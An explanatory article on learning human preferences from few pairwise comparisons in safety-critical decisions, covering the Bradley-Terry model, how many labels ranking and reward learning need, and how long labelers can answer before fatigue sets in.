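# Learning from human preferences with few pairwise labels in safety-critical decisions

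## What is preference learning, and why are labels scarce when safety is at stake?

Preference learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system infers what a person values from the person's choices between options. The usual question is a pairwise comparison, which asks which of two options is better. *Preference learning along multiple criteria* (Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues, 2021) words it as "Do you prefer object A or object B?" The objects might be two replies from a chatbot or two ways for a car to take a bend. The person who answers is the labeler, and each answer is a pairwise label. Stanford's textbook *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) presents the approach as a substitute for defining a machine's goal by hand.

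Even a goal that sounds simple can be hard to define by hand. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which extended preference learning to large neural networks, gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. A programmer would need to express a well-scrambled egg as a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a rough attempt will often produce a robot that scores well on that function but scrambles the egg badly.

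People are often bad at showing a machine what to do, which is the obvious alternative to comparing its performances. The thesis *Learning Preferences* (2022) lists some reasons: operating a robot from a distance is difficult, a robot arm may have more joints than a person can coordinate, and human attention is limited. To make a comparison, a labeler only has to recognise the better performance. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture on training language models, Lambert points out that people can likewise tell which of two answers is better long before they can write the better one.

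*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) gives the usual reason for asking people to compare options rather than score them out of ten: people find relative judgements easier and make them more reliably than absolute ones. Comparisons also help when people use words differently. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (Shankar, Ding and Gao, 2026), which is about robots for people with paralysis, notes that users differ over what counts as a "slow" robot. Users who disagree about the word can still say which of two movements they prefer.

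### The reward function and the Bradley-Terry formula

Most preference learning assumes that a labeler's choices follow from a reward function, a rule that gives each option A a number r(A), with higher numbers for better options. The labeler never states these numbers and may not be aware of them, so the learner has to infer them from the choices.

People are also inconsistent, particularly when two options are close, so the learner needs a formula that turns rewards into probabilities of choice. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

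P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose a robot can approach a wheelchair slowly (option A) or briskly (option B). If both options have the same reward for the user, the gap is 0 and the user picks each with probability 1/2. If the gap is 1 in favour of the slow approach, the probability that the user picks it is 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 0.73. With a gap of 3, it rises to about 0.95. Elo ratings in chess work similarly, with the difference in points giving the probability that one player beats the other.

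The formula depends only on the difference between the two options' rewards. Adding 10 to every reward changes none of the predictions, so a reward of 4 is meaningful only relative to another option's reward. This matters when safety is at stake, because a label that ranks A above B doesn't show whether either is acceptable.

The formula also implies that the chance of a mistake approaches zero as the gap grows. But real labelers make mistakes even on easy questions, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that one answer in ten is random. The probability of a correct answer is then about 0.91 for a gap of 3, and it never exceeds 0.95.

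Giving each option a single number greatly simplifies people's preferences. Lambert objects that preferences drift over time, depend on how the question is framed, and sometimes run in circles (A over B, B over C, C over A), which no assignment of numbers can reproduce. Single numbers can still represent preferences in which features interact. Shankar and colleagues describe a user who prefers a fast robot to a slow one and a silent robot to a talkative one, but strongly dislikes a robot that is both fast and silent because it is startling. A reward function that adds a score for speed to a score for silence will misrepresent this user's preferences. Scoring each combination separately can capture them, but it requires more answers because there are more numbers to learn.

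### From labels to behaviour

A reward model is a learned estimate of the reward function, now usually a neural network. Training adjusts the network so that its predicted probabilities match the labelers' recorded choices as closely as possible. The standard measure of mismatch is the cross-entropy loss, which is the sum over all labels of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeler's choice.

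If the current estimate puts A ahead of B by 3 and the labeler chose A, the pair adds about 0.05 to the loss. If the labeler chose B, the pair adds about 3.05, and the program moves the two estimated rewards closer together. It repeats these small corrections across all the labels until the total loss stops falling. Christiano and colleagues let labelers declare a tie, which counted as half a vote for each side, and discarded any pair a labeler felt unable to compare.

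Zhao and Jun outline how preference learning works for a language model. The model writes two responses to the same prompt, a labeler picks one, and engineers fit a reward model to many such picks. They then train the language model by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The language model writes a new response, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The reward model replaces the labeler at this stage, so no person has to read the responses.

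Robots learn in much the same way. In Christiano and colleagues' set-up, a simulated robot acts, software cuts its behaviour into clips of one to two seconds, and a labeler compares the clips in pairs. The reward model learns from these comparisons while the robot's policy (its rule for choosing actions) trains to maximize the predicted reward. These steps run at the same time, so the robot keeps producing new behaviour for the labeler to compare.

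In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) take a different approach to a simulated driving task. They first train a "world model", a learned simulator, on recordings of past drives. A user then drives in it for a few minutes, going onto the grass if needed, and afterwards compares pairs of segments from those drives, giving a reason for each choice. Once in use, the car simulates many sequences of steering and braking in the world model, scores each with the reward model, and carries out the beginning of the best one.

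In all these designs, the labels cover a tiny part of what the system will do. The rest of its behavior depends on how well the reward model generalizes from a person's answers to unlabeled situations.

### Which decisions are safety-critical

A decision is safety-critical if a wrong choice can cause death, injury or other serious and irreversible harm. Allocating donor organs is one example. When two patients match the only available kidney, the one who does not receive it may die before the next offer, and the kidney cannot be reassigned after the transplant. The choice depends on factors such as medical urgency, time already spent waiting and the years of life that a transplant is likely to add, but there is no agreed way to weigh them against each other. This is a good reason to try learning the trade-off from the choices of people who understand it, but also to worry about learning it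 badly.

The danger in clinical advice is harder to see. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Preferred, Not Safer* that real clinical questions often leave out information a doctor would need, and that a small factual error, an omitted warning sign or an overconfident phrase can later lead to significant harm. A bad answer may look almost exactly like a good one, so a labeler needs training and must read slowly to notice, for example, a missing line about chest pain.

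In driving and robot navigation, the harm is conspicuous but infrequent. Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), who study robots that move among people in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, describe safety-critical outcomes such as collisions as rare but highly consequential. Much of what a passenger cares about has little to do with collisions. Bhatia and colleagues illustrate their paper with one driving policy built for comfort and another built for speed, and a reasonable person could want either. But the same setting may affect both preference and safety. How briskly a car approaches a pedestrian crossing is a matter of taste only up to the point where it endangers someone's life. In *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles*, Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues (2023) write the traffic rules as logical formulas and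 use comparisons only to settle how the car drives within them. Their approach requires someone to state the rule in advance, which is easy for a stop sign but is the whole difficulty in the kidney example.

### Why labels are few

Labels are scarce partly because expertise is expensive. Zhao and Jun call preference labels expensive in general, and more so in applications such as medical assistance, where each label may require expert knowledge and careful judgement. For example, only a clinician can say which of two dosing plans is safer, and labelling takes clinicians' time away from patients.

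Money can solve that problem, at least in principle, but it helps much less when the preference belongs to one person. Shankar and colleagues give the example of a wheelchair user with a spinal cord injury, who may want the robot to keep farther away, to protect the chair, and to approach more slowly. Asking a thousand strangers how close they would let a robot come would not reveal what this user wants. The same problem arises in milder form with language models. In *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment*, Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) object that existing methods for fitting a model's responses to an individual either ask that person many questions or require a written statement of what they want.

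The options themselves are also hard to produce. A labeler needs some form of the behaviour to compare, and nobody may stage a crash to ask whether it was worse than a near miss. Kazantzidis and colleagues point out that a car learning by trial and error would have to hit a post to learn not to hit posts. Their learned simulator is one solution, since a user can drive off the road in it without hurting anyone. But a simulator trained on recordings of careful driving has few accidents to learn from, so there is no strong reason to trust how it simulates them. In medicine and organ allocation, labelers judge written cases instead. Because a kidney can go to only one patient, nobody can check which choice would have turned out better.

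### Pooled labeling and individual labeling

Discussions of "human feedback" often conflate two different situations. In the first, pooled labeling, many people supply thousands of answers and the learner treats them as evidence about one shared reward function. Companies train and rank language models this way. Lambert puts a typical contract for human data at about $500,000, and says much of the first batches is thrown away while buyer and supplier work out what they want. Labels also come from public voting. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses 6,858 comparisons from Code Arena, a site where users ask two unnamed models to build a website and vote for the result they prefer.

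In individual or expert labeling, a single user or a few specialists give only tens of answers. These labels are sparse, meaning that most possible pairs are never compared. Twenty options make 190 pairs, so thirty answers leave 160 uncompared. Each error also has more influence. One careless answer among thirty may determine which way the robot passes the wheelchair, whereas it would have almost no effect among ten thousand.

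Expert judgement does not always fall into the second group. Elhassan and colleagues analyse 26,804 comparisons from more than 736 clinicians in over 28 countries, which is clearly pooled labeling. However, the average is at most about 36 comparisons per clinician. The collection is large only on the assumption that the clinicians are judging the same thing, so that their answers can be combined across countries.

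Whether labels can be pooled therefore depends more on whether people share a reward function than on who gives the labels. People presumably share one, or should, when judging the accuracy of a drug dose, but they plainly don't when judging how close a robot should come to their own bodies. A hospital's policy on who receives a kidney lies somewhere in between. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) proposes an intermediate design that groups similar users and combines the answers within each group, because one person's labels are sparse and noisy.

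A stronger claim about the individual setting is that even tens of pairs can overwhelm a user. Shankar and colleagues come closest to stating it. They write that evaluating dozens of robot configurations by hand causes severe physical fatigue and cognitive overload, but they are describing people with profound motor impairments, such as those with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that progressively paralyses the body. The same number wouldn't necessarily overwhelm a transplant surgeon or a commuter. *FARPLS* (2024), which presents a labeling tool for recorded robot movements, starts from the milder and more general concern that people may tire when comparing many pairs and then give worse labels.

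Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, take nearly the opposite view. They regard preference questions as a low-effort way to learn from a person, provided that the robot asks about the right things and the person knows what to look for. The two views are compatible if the effort depends on the pair, and two-second clips of a walking robot are surely easier to compare than treatment plans for a patient with several illnesses. Tens of comparisons are a problem only when the learner needs more of them than the person can answer well.

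## How many comparisons does a preference learner need?

In the easiest case, the labeler never makes a mistake and the learner must rank n options from best to worst. Asking about every pair would take n(n − 1)/2 questions, but many of the answers would be redundant, because a consistent labeler who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C.

A learner that starts with no information about the order of n options needs at least log₂(n!) pairwise comparisons, rounded up, to be sure of finding it. There are n! possible orders (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), so three options have 3 × 2 × 1 = 6. Each comparison has two possible answers, so m comparisons can distinguish at most 2^m orders, and 2^m must be at least n!.

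| Options | Possible pairs | Fewest error-free answers for a full ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 22 |
| 20 | 190 | 62 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 215 |

Jamieson and Nowak (2011) point out in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* that standard sorting methods come close to this minimum by using earlier answers to pick the next question. A perfectly reliable doctor could rank ten treatment plans with about two dozen comparisons, but fifty plans would take more than two hundred.

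Some tasks need less than a full ranking. Finding the best of twenty options takes only 19 error-free comparisons, as in a knockout tournament, because each of the other 19 options has to lose only once. But a hospital that allocates kidneys needs more than a single winner, because its rule must also rank future patients.

### What wrong answers cost

Suppose the labeler picks the better option only 60% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry model, this corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.4, so the two options are close. Asking the same question three times and taking the majority answer raises the labeler's accuracy only to 65%.

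If the labeler is right 60% of the time, the learner needs about 65 answers for the majority to be right with 95% probability. On average, 39 of the 65 are correct, with a standard deviation of about 4, so the number of correct answers falls below the 33 needed for a majority about one time in twenty. The learner needs only 15 answers if the labeler is right 70% of the time and three at 90%, but about 270 at 55%.

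The number of comparisons needed to tell which of two options is better grows with the inverse square of the distance between 50% and the probability that one is preferred to the other, so halving that distance roughly quadruples the number needed. Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul (2018) observe in *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* that if the probability is exactly 50%, no finite number of comparisons can show which option is better.

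Could a cleverer method than majority voting avoid this cost? Ren, Liu and Shroff (2019), in *On Sample Complexity Upper and Lower Bounds for Exact Ranking*, prove that it can't. They consider any method that returns the exact ranking of n options with probability at least 1 − δ, including methods that choose each question after seeing the previous answers. Under mild conditions, the number of answers must grow at least as fast as

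Σᵢ (1/Δᵢ²) × log(n/δ)

where Δᵢ is the distance from 50% in the comparison between option i and its nearest neighbour in the ranking. Their proof assumes that answers are independent and that there is one true ranking. The bound also holds if the learner knows that the labeler follows the Bradley-Terry model.

The log(n/δ) factor is there because a ranking depends on many verdicts all being correct. Suppose a program sorts twenty options using 62 questions, each of which a person answers correctly 60% of the time. If it asks each question 65 times and takes the majority answer, each verdict is 95% reliable, but all 62 are correct only 4% of the time. The ranking will therefore almost certainly contain a mistake, even after about 4,000 answers.

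This example overstates the difficulty of most real rankings, in which only neighbouring options are so close. It also treats every mistake as equally serious, when swapping two nearly identical treatment plans may do no harm. Alovisetti, Mussi and Metelli (2026), in *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models*, therefore accept any ranking that reverses only pairs whose rewards differ by less than a tolerance ε, so exact ties no longer make the task impossible. When ε is small compared with the noise in people's judgements, the number of observations in their bounds grows roughly as 1/ε², so halving ε roughly quadruples it.

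The arithmetic on repeats assumes that labeling errors are independent, which is plausible when 65 people each answer once. Jamieson and Nowak argue that a single person may give the same wrong answer every time, in which case repeating the question doesn't help. Their workaround is to decide between A and B indirectly, by asking the person to compare each with several options that probably rank between them.

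They tested this on people's judgements of how similar 100 audio signals were. With the signals placed on a two-dimensional map, the program used an average of 14.5% of the possible comparisons, or about 700 answers, per ranking. These rankings disagreed with the human judgements on 31% of pairs. Much of this error came from the map rather than from a shortage of answers, since the map itself disagreed with the human judgements on 23% of pairs.

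### Fewer unknowns

The counts above treat every option as unrelated to the others. In practice, options usually differ in a few describable ways, and one answer can then determine the preferred option in many pairs.

Suppose twenty robot movements differ only in how far the robot stays from a wheelchair. The user has a favourite distance and likes a movement less the further it is from that distance. If the user prefers 1 metre to 1.4 metres, the favourite must be below the midpoint, 1.2 metres. Twenty distances have 190 midpoints, which divide the line into at most 191 intervals, each with its own ranking. By halving the remaining intervals with each question, the learner can find the right one in eight questions instead of 62.

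With two features, such as distance and speed, the same counting gives at most 17,006 rankings, so the learner needs at least 15 questions. Jamieson and Nowak show that with n options and d features, the number of possible rankings grows roughly as n^(2d), while the number of questions needed grows only as d × log n. Their algorithm goes through the pairs and skips any whose order follows from earlier answers. In simulations with 100 options, it never used more than twice the theoretical minimum number of questions.

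Random questions are far less efficient. To determine the whole ranking, the learner needs the comparisons that bound the region where the user's favourite lies, and a random draw will probably miss some of them. By Jamieson and Nowak's formula, 60 random questions about twenty options have at most a 10% chance of determining the full ranking if there are two features, and less than a 0.3% chance if there are five. To guarantee that the ranking is probably right, the learner has to draw almost every pair.

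These results depend on strong assumptions. The learner must know every option's position on every feature, and the labeler must make no errors. The figure of d × log n is also an average over equally likely rankings, and some arrangements need at least n − 1 questions. The comparison with random questions applies to learning an exact ranking, and a learner that only needs to predict most choices can manage with fewer questions. A later section covers how much well-chosen questions help with real people.

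Preference learners for robots commonly use a simpler description, in which the reward is a weighted sum of the features:

r(A) = w₁f₁(A) + w₂f₂(A) + … + w_d f_d(A)

Here f₁ might be the robot's speed and w₁ the importance of speed to this user. The learner now has to estimate d weights, regardless of the number of options, and it can score a new movement without any new comparisons. However, an interaction between features, such as the dislike of robots that are both fast and silent, needs an extra feature with its own weight.

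### How much one answer teaches

Statisticians measure what an answer contributes to such an estimate by its Fisher information, which describes how sharply the data distinguish the true weights from slightly different ones. For a Bradley-Terry model with a weighted sum of features, it is

I(w) = Σ p(1 − p) xx′

The sum has one term for each answer. For each pair, x lists the differences between the two options' features, xx′ is the table of products of those differences, and p is the probability that the labeler chooses the first option. The inverse of I(w) gives the approximate variances of the estimated weights, and their square roots are the standard errors.

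Suppose there are five features, scaled so that the differences are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1. On average, xx′ is then the identity matrix, so each answer adds p(1 − p) to the information about every weight. If all five weights are near 0.5, p(1 − p) averages about 0.2. After 20 answers, the information about each weight is 20 × 0.2 = 4, and the standard error is 1/√4 = 0.5. After 60 answers, the standard error is 1/√12, or about 0.29.

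A weight of 0.5 means that a typical difference in that feature, with all else equal, raises the chance that the user chooses an option from 50% to 62%. After 20 answers, the learner has about a one-in-six chance of getting the sign of such a weight wrong, for example by inferring that the user likes the robot to come closer when the opposite is true. The chance of getting all five signs right is about 42% after 20 answers and 81% after 60. Estimating the strength of each preference fairly precisely, with a standard error of 0.1, takes 500 answers. The figures for 20 answers are probably optimistic because the formula is an approximation for large samples.

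The factor p(1 − p) explains why near-certain answers reveal little about the weights. It is 0.25 when both answers are equally likely, 0.09 when p is 0.9 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. Everyone would give the same answer if asked whether the robot should stop at a comfortable distance or hit the wheelchair. That answer confirms the direction of the preference, but weights of 5 and 50 both predict it, so the learner can't tell them apart.

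A question that the user is equally likely to answer either way can still be uninformative, because the two options may be nearly identical, which makes x close to zero. With a single feature and a weight of 1, the information is 0.20 for a difference of 1, 0.44 for a difference of 2.4, and only 0.02 for a difference of 8. The most informative question in this case is one that the user answers the same way about 92% of the time.

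Near-certain answers can also stop the standard calculation from working. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (Bong and Rinaldo, 2022) explains that if one option wins every comparison, its best-fitting reward is infinite. A finite solution exists only if, for every way of splitting the options into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. The paper proves a condition under which this is likely. For twenty options with comparisons spread evenly over all pairs and p(1 − p) at 0.2, the condition requires about 285 answers, and even then it guarantees only that the probability of having no finite solution is below 45%. Practical programs avoid infinite rewards by pulling every estimate towards zero. With few answers, the size of an extreme reward then depends heavily on how strong a pull the programmer chose.

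General guarantees for feature-based learning are no more helpful at this scale. *On the Sample Complexity of Rank Regression from Pairwise Comparisons* (Kadıoğlu, Tian and colleagues, 2021) shows that on the order of dN log³N/ε² random comparisons among N examples are enough to learn d weights to within an error ε, if the features follow a normal distribution. With five features, twenty examples, an error of 0.5 and the unknown constant set to 1, the formula gives more than 10,000 comparisons, although there are only 190 pairs. The theorem describes how the requirement grows when N is large, but it gives no usable number for someone who can collect 60 answers.

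### Why the pairs must be connected

The estimates so far have assumed that comparisons are spread evenly. To see why this matters, we can draw each option as a dot and join two dots whenever the labeler has compared them. If the drawing splits into two pieces, Bong and Rinaldo note, no number of comparisons within the pieces can rank an option in one against an option in the other. A hospital that asks its surgeons to compare children only with children and adults only with adults could collect a million answers and still not know how they would choose between a child and an adult.

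A set of pairs that connects all the options may still be a poor choice. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) derives the smallest worst-case error that any method can guarantee when each option has a separate reward. It assumes that the pairs are connected and fixed in advance, and that the size of the rewards has a known limit. For well-chosen pairs, the total squared error is on the order of n²/m, where n is the number of options and m the number of answers. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model by maximum likelihood, the standard training method, achieves this up to a constant. The squared error per option is therefore on the order of n/m, so twice as many options need about twice as many answers for the same accuracy.

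From the Fisher information, with twenty separate rewards, 60 answers and p(1 − p) at 0.2, the standard error of each reward is at best about 0.87, three times that of a weight in the five-feature example. Matching that example's 0.29 would take about 540 answers. Needing fewer answers is the main benefit of describing options by features when labels are sparse.

Shah and colleagues also show that comparing every option with one common reference is as good as comparing all pairs, up to a constant factor. Comparing options in a chain, the first with the second, the second with the third and so on, is much worse because errors add up along it. The error grows at least as n³/m. If 60 answers cover the 19 links between twenty options, the standard error of the difference between the two ends is about 5.5. With a common reference, it is about 1.8 for any two of the other options. For small samples,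 Shah and colleagues recommend comparing each option with a few others, arranged so that no group of options is linked to the rest by only a few comparisons.

When rewards depend on features, the same requirement applies to the features. If both robots in every pair move at the same speed, the answers contain no information about the weight for speed. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) extends Shah and colleagues' upper bound to learning rewards that depend on features.

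In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) generalize the idea further, to any class of reward functions, including neural networks. By their measure, connectivity is low when two reward functions can agree on the compared pairs but disagree on the options that matter later. For separate rewards, the measure reduces to the one in Shah and colleagues' bounds. For weighted features, it is the information about the least-tested combination of features, apart from the factor p(1 − p).

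They use it to bound the learner's accuracy, meaning the share of new pairs that it puts in the right order. For any threshold k,

accuracy ≥ (share of pairs with a reward gap of at least k) − D × C/(k²λ)

where λ is the connectivity, D is a constant and C is a term that is larger for more flexible models and shrinks as answers accumulate. The bound assumes that the true reward function is one the model can represent. Wide gaps help because a moderate error in the estimated rewards won't reverse the order. This is compatible with the earlier point that near-certain answers teach little: a large gap is easy to get in the right order but hard to measure.

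Pukdee and colleagues also consider people who don't follow the Bradley-Terry formula, for example because they prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Training then recovers the Bradley-Terry model that best matches their choice probabilities on the pairs in the data, with frequently compared pairs counting for more. More labels bring the learner closer to that model, which may still be wrong. In a test with simulated labels, 131,072 comparisons reduced the average error in predicted choice probabilities to 0.03 when the labels followed the formula, but only to 0.07 when they didn't. With 128 comparisons, the errors were 0.07 and 0.10, and the shortage of labels caused more error than the wrong formula did.

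A further test used real preference data about chatbot answers. Pukdee and colleagues trained a reward model on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested all four models on questions from one of the datasets, UltraFeedback. Another reward model supplied the "right" answers in this test, so the figures measure agreement with that model rather than with people. The model trained on UltraFeedback ordered 82% of test pairs correctly. The models trained on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, which emphasize safety and had low connectivity to the test questions, scored 74% and 75%. The model trained on SHP, which had the highest connectivity, scored 78%. With the same number of labels, the choice of pairs made a difference of up to eight percentage points.

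### The numbers in practice

Deep preference learning began with hundreds or thousands of labels per task. Cao, Wong and Lin (2020) say in *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the method of Christiano and colleagues needs at least 5,500 human answers, which is the number Christiano and colleagues collected for each Atari video game. They used 700 for simulated robots. Even 700 is more than ten times the 60 answers in the five-feature example.

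Cao and colleagues reduced the number of labels by up to 30% by training a second program to predict some of the answers. A 30% reduction would bring 5,500 labels down to 3,850. Their experiments also used a simulated labeler, which always prefers the clip with the higher true reward. A person who gets tired or changes their mind would probably have to answer more questions for the same result.

Language models were trained on still more comparisons. For InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, about 40 contractors ranked sets of four to nine responses to some 33,000 prompts. Even if every set had only four responses, that makes roughly 200,000 pairs. This total overstates how much information people gave the learner, because some pairs in a ranking follow from others. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, but by the counting argument it contains no more information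 than 19 yes-or-no answers.

Recent datasets vary widely in size, partly because many of the labels no longer come from people. The clinicians' comparisons and Code Arena votes described earlier came entirely from people, and each collection has fewer than 30,000 comparisons. Skywork-Reward-V2 (2025), the reward model that supplied the test answers for Pukdee and colleagues, was trained on about 26 million pairs that people and AI labelers selected together. Of the four datasets in that test, HH-RLHF records paid workers' choices, SHP draws on Reddit votes, and UltraFeedback uses labels from GPT-4.

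Some studies report success with very little data, but the number of items can be much smaller than the number of comparisons. Kadıoğlu and colleagues cite a medical study that trained a neural network with 5.9 million parameters on comparisons among 80 images. It reached an AUC of 0.92, meaning that it scored a random positive case above a random negative one 92% of the time. But 80 images make 3,160 possible pairs, so even a small set of images may require thousands of expert judgements.

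These systems need so many comparisons partly because they have many weights to learn. Pukdee and colleagues kept an existing language model fixed and trained only a weighted sum of its features, the same kind of reward function as in the wheelchair example. Their language model describes each answer with 4,096 features, whereas a robot's designer might choose five. With five features, tens of comparisons can reveal the direction of a user's stronger preferences, if the designer has picked the features that matter to that user.

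## How many comparisons can one person answer?

In the earlier example with five features, the learner needed about 60 answers to have a good chance of getting the direction of every preference right. Whether one person can give that many depends on how long each answer takes and whether the answers get worse along the way. Survey researchers have studied both, because one of their standard methods is to ask people to make many choices in a row. Their results contradict the general claim that tens of pairs overwhelm a person, but they also suggest when it would be true.

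### Time per answer

People compare pictures quickly. In *Simple Surveys*, Sengupta, Srebro and Evans (2019) asked workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for short online jobs, which of two street scenes looked safer, which of two artworks they preferred or which of two animal clips was funnier. Each worker compared 100 pairs on one of these topics. The median time per question started at three to four seconds and then fell, so 100 comparisons took about seven minutes or less.

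People can compare options described by a few numbers just as quickly. In *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making*, Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues (2018) gave 50 Mechanical Turk workers one minute to choose between job offers that differed in salary, days of working from home and length of probation. The workers answered 15 pairs on average, or one every four seconds, and most called the effort acceptable. The design made the task easier by carrying the winner of each comparison into the next, so workers had only one new offer to read each time. They also answered on behalf of an invented person whose wishes the researchers had described, so they didn't have to work out their own preferences.

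Two traffic experts at the city of Amsterdam tried the same program on a real choice between ways of regulating traffic in one of the city's busiest areas. Each option came with 11 figures for delays and queues. One expert answered 22 questions in just over four minutes (about 11 seconds each), and the other answered 20 in just over two and a half (about 8 seconds each). Both could stop as soon as they were satisfied with the best option so far. They ended up with different options, so either they wanted different things or at least one of them stopped too early.

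Videos take longer because a labeler can't skim them. In the first study for *FARPLS*, twelve people each compared 36 pairs of recordings in which a robot arm picks up a can and puts it in a bin. They took 15.4 minutes on average, or about 26 seconds per pair, but individual times ranged from six to 22 minutes, so a number of questions that suits one labeler may be far too many for another.

Choosing between written descriptions can take about as long as choosing between videos. Dall’Ora, Barker and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing the rota*, asked 1,449 nurses in the United Kingdom to choose between two working patterns 12 times. Each pattern had six features, including night work, weekends off and pay. The median response time was 7 minutes and 12 seconds, which allows at most 36 seconds per pair.

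Long clinical texts take much longer to compare. If a doctor has to read a patient's question of 100 words and two answers of 300 words each, reading alone takes nearly three minutes at a typical speed of about 240 words a minute. Checking doses and thinking about what is missing take more time.

With pictures, 60 answers take about four minutes, and the 500 answers needed to estimate the strength of each preference fairly precisely take about half an hour. With the robot videos, 60 answers take 26 minutes and 500 take three and a half hours. With the clinical texts, 60 answers take about three hours and 500 take more than 24 hours.

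### Fatigue and learning

Answering more comparisons takes more time, and people may also answer less carefully as they go on. Most of the evidence for this comes from discrete choice experiments, surveys in which people repeatedly choose between options described by a few features. Researchers use the choices to estimate how much each feature matters, which is a form of preference learning. When each question has two options, the usual statistical model is Bradley-Terry, with each option's score a weighted sum of its features.

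Reynolds, Popova and colleagues (2025), in the primer *Discrete choice experiments*, cite some evidence that people drop out more often and answer more randomly as the number of questions approaches 20 or more, perhaps because they are tired. They also call the maximum length controversial. A review of surveys in tobacco-control research found between 4 and 24 questions, with an average of 10.4. Reynolds and colleagues say that a question most often shows four options, so these numbers don't translate directly into pairs. Twenty questions with four options involve twice as much reading as twenty pairs.

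In *Testing a discrete choice experiment including duration to value health states*, Bansback, Hole and colleagues (2014) measured fatigue directly. They asked 1,799 members of a British online panel to answer 15 questions, in three blocks of five. Every question was a choice between two imagined futures. In each, the person would live for one, five or ten years with a certain degree of pain, anxiety and difficulty with everyday life, and then die. Each block came first for some people, second for others and last for the rest, so the later questions were no harder than the earlier ones.

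The later answers were more random, which in the Bradley-Terry formula has the same effect as shrinking every reward gap. A gap that counted as 1 in the first block counted as 0.92 in the second and 0.87 in the third, so the chance of choosing the better option in such a pair fell from 73% to 70%.

This loss is small compared with the value of asking more questions. When two options are close, the information in an answer falls with the square of the shrinkage. An answer in the third block therefore carried about 75% as much information as one in the first, and all 15 answers carried about as much as 13 first-block answers.

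Suppose the decline continued at the same rate for 60 questions, far more than Bansback and colleagues measured. Each of the last five answers would be worth about a fifth of a fresh one, and all 60 together would be worth about 31 fresh ones. In the five-feature example, the standard error of each weight would be 0.40 instead of 0.29. The last few questions would still help, but perhaps not enough to justify the user's time.

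Fatigue does more damage when it changes what people pay attention to than when it only causes random mistakes. Random mistakes shrink all the weights in the same proportion, so if a user cares twice as much about distance as about speed, the estimates still show that. Reynolds and colleagues note that extra randomness needn't bias the results. But a tired user who starts looking only at speed will give consistent answers that misrepresent the trade-off between distance and speed.

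Bansback and colleagues checked for such a change by estimating the weights separately from each block. The differences between the blocks were only just statistically significant, and the first and third blocks implied very similar values for the 3,125 possible health states (correlation 0.985). This is reassuring about the average person but less so about any one user, because the effects of different people's shortcuts can cancel out in an average.

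Other studies differ on how much fatigue matters. Bansback and colleagues cite one in which the quality of answers differed little between surveys of 16 and 32 questions, and another in which quality depended heavily on whether one group of people was given 9 or 15 questions.

Lagerkvist, Hess and Johansson (2017), in *How Much Credence Does It Take?*, describe a similar dispute. They gave 336 Swedish beef buyers 22 questions with three products each. Citing Bradley and Daly, they write that most analysts would expect fatigue after that many questions. But they also cite Hess, Hensher and Daly, who tested whether the randomness of people's answers changed with the number of questions. Hess, Hensher and Daly found no fatigue effect in five datasets from several disciplines, after accounting for how familiar people were with the market.

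The findings may conflict less than they seem to, because Bansback and colleagues had almost 27,000 answers, enough to detect a decline that a smaller survey would miss. Whether 15 questions shrink the reward gaps by 13% or not at all, a designer who can get answers from only one person should keep asking well past the fifteenth question.

People can also improve with practice. Reynolds and colleagues note that the first few answers may be unusually random and suggest starting with some training questions. Lagerkvist and colleagues cite studies in which people relied mostly on brand or country of origin at first, but less as they went on.

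People can change their preferences as they compare examples, which causes problems when there are few labels. One participant in the first *FARPLS* study began by favouring movements that didn't knock the can over, because he thought the robot couldn't pick up a fallen can. He then saw it push a can over and grasp it, and changed his mind about how much collisions mattered. If he had given only 20 answers and changed his mind after the fifth, a quarter of the data would describe a preference he no longer held.

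When a person's answers change during a survey, it can be hard to tell whether the cause is learning or fatigue. In the survey by Dall'Ora and colleagues, the nurses' dislike of losing whole weekends grew stronger over the 12 questions, while their preferences about night work and pay stayed fairly stable. The nurses may have worked out what mattered most to them, or they may have become tired and relied on a single feature. Dall'Ora and colleagues mention a third possibility, that the nurses were adjusting their answers strategically.

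*FARPLS* warns that people labeling robot behavior get tired, but its evidence for this is weaker than the survey results. In interviews, the twelve participants reported trouble staying focused. Some of their replies were predictions, because the interviewers also asked what further difficulties they might face with more pairs. The interviews don't show that errors increased.

### People who answered dozens of pairs

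Several studies have asked each participant for far more than 20 answers. In one, Mechanical Turk workers compared 100 pairs of pictures. Finishing the survey sooner freed them for other paid work, so their falling response times could reflect either practice or carelessness. Sengupta and colleagues also removed everyone who didn't finish, so we can't tell from their results how many people gave up.

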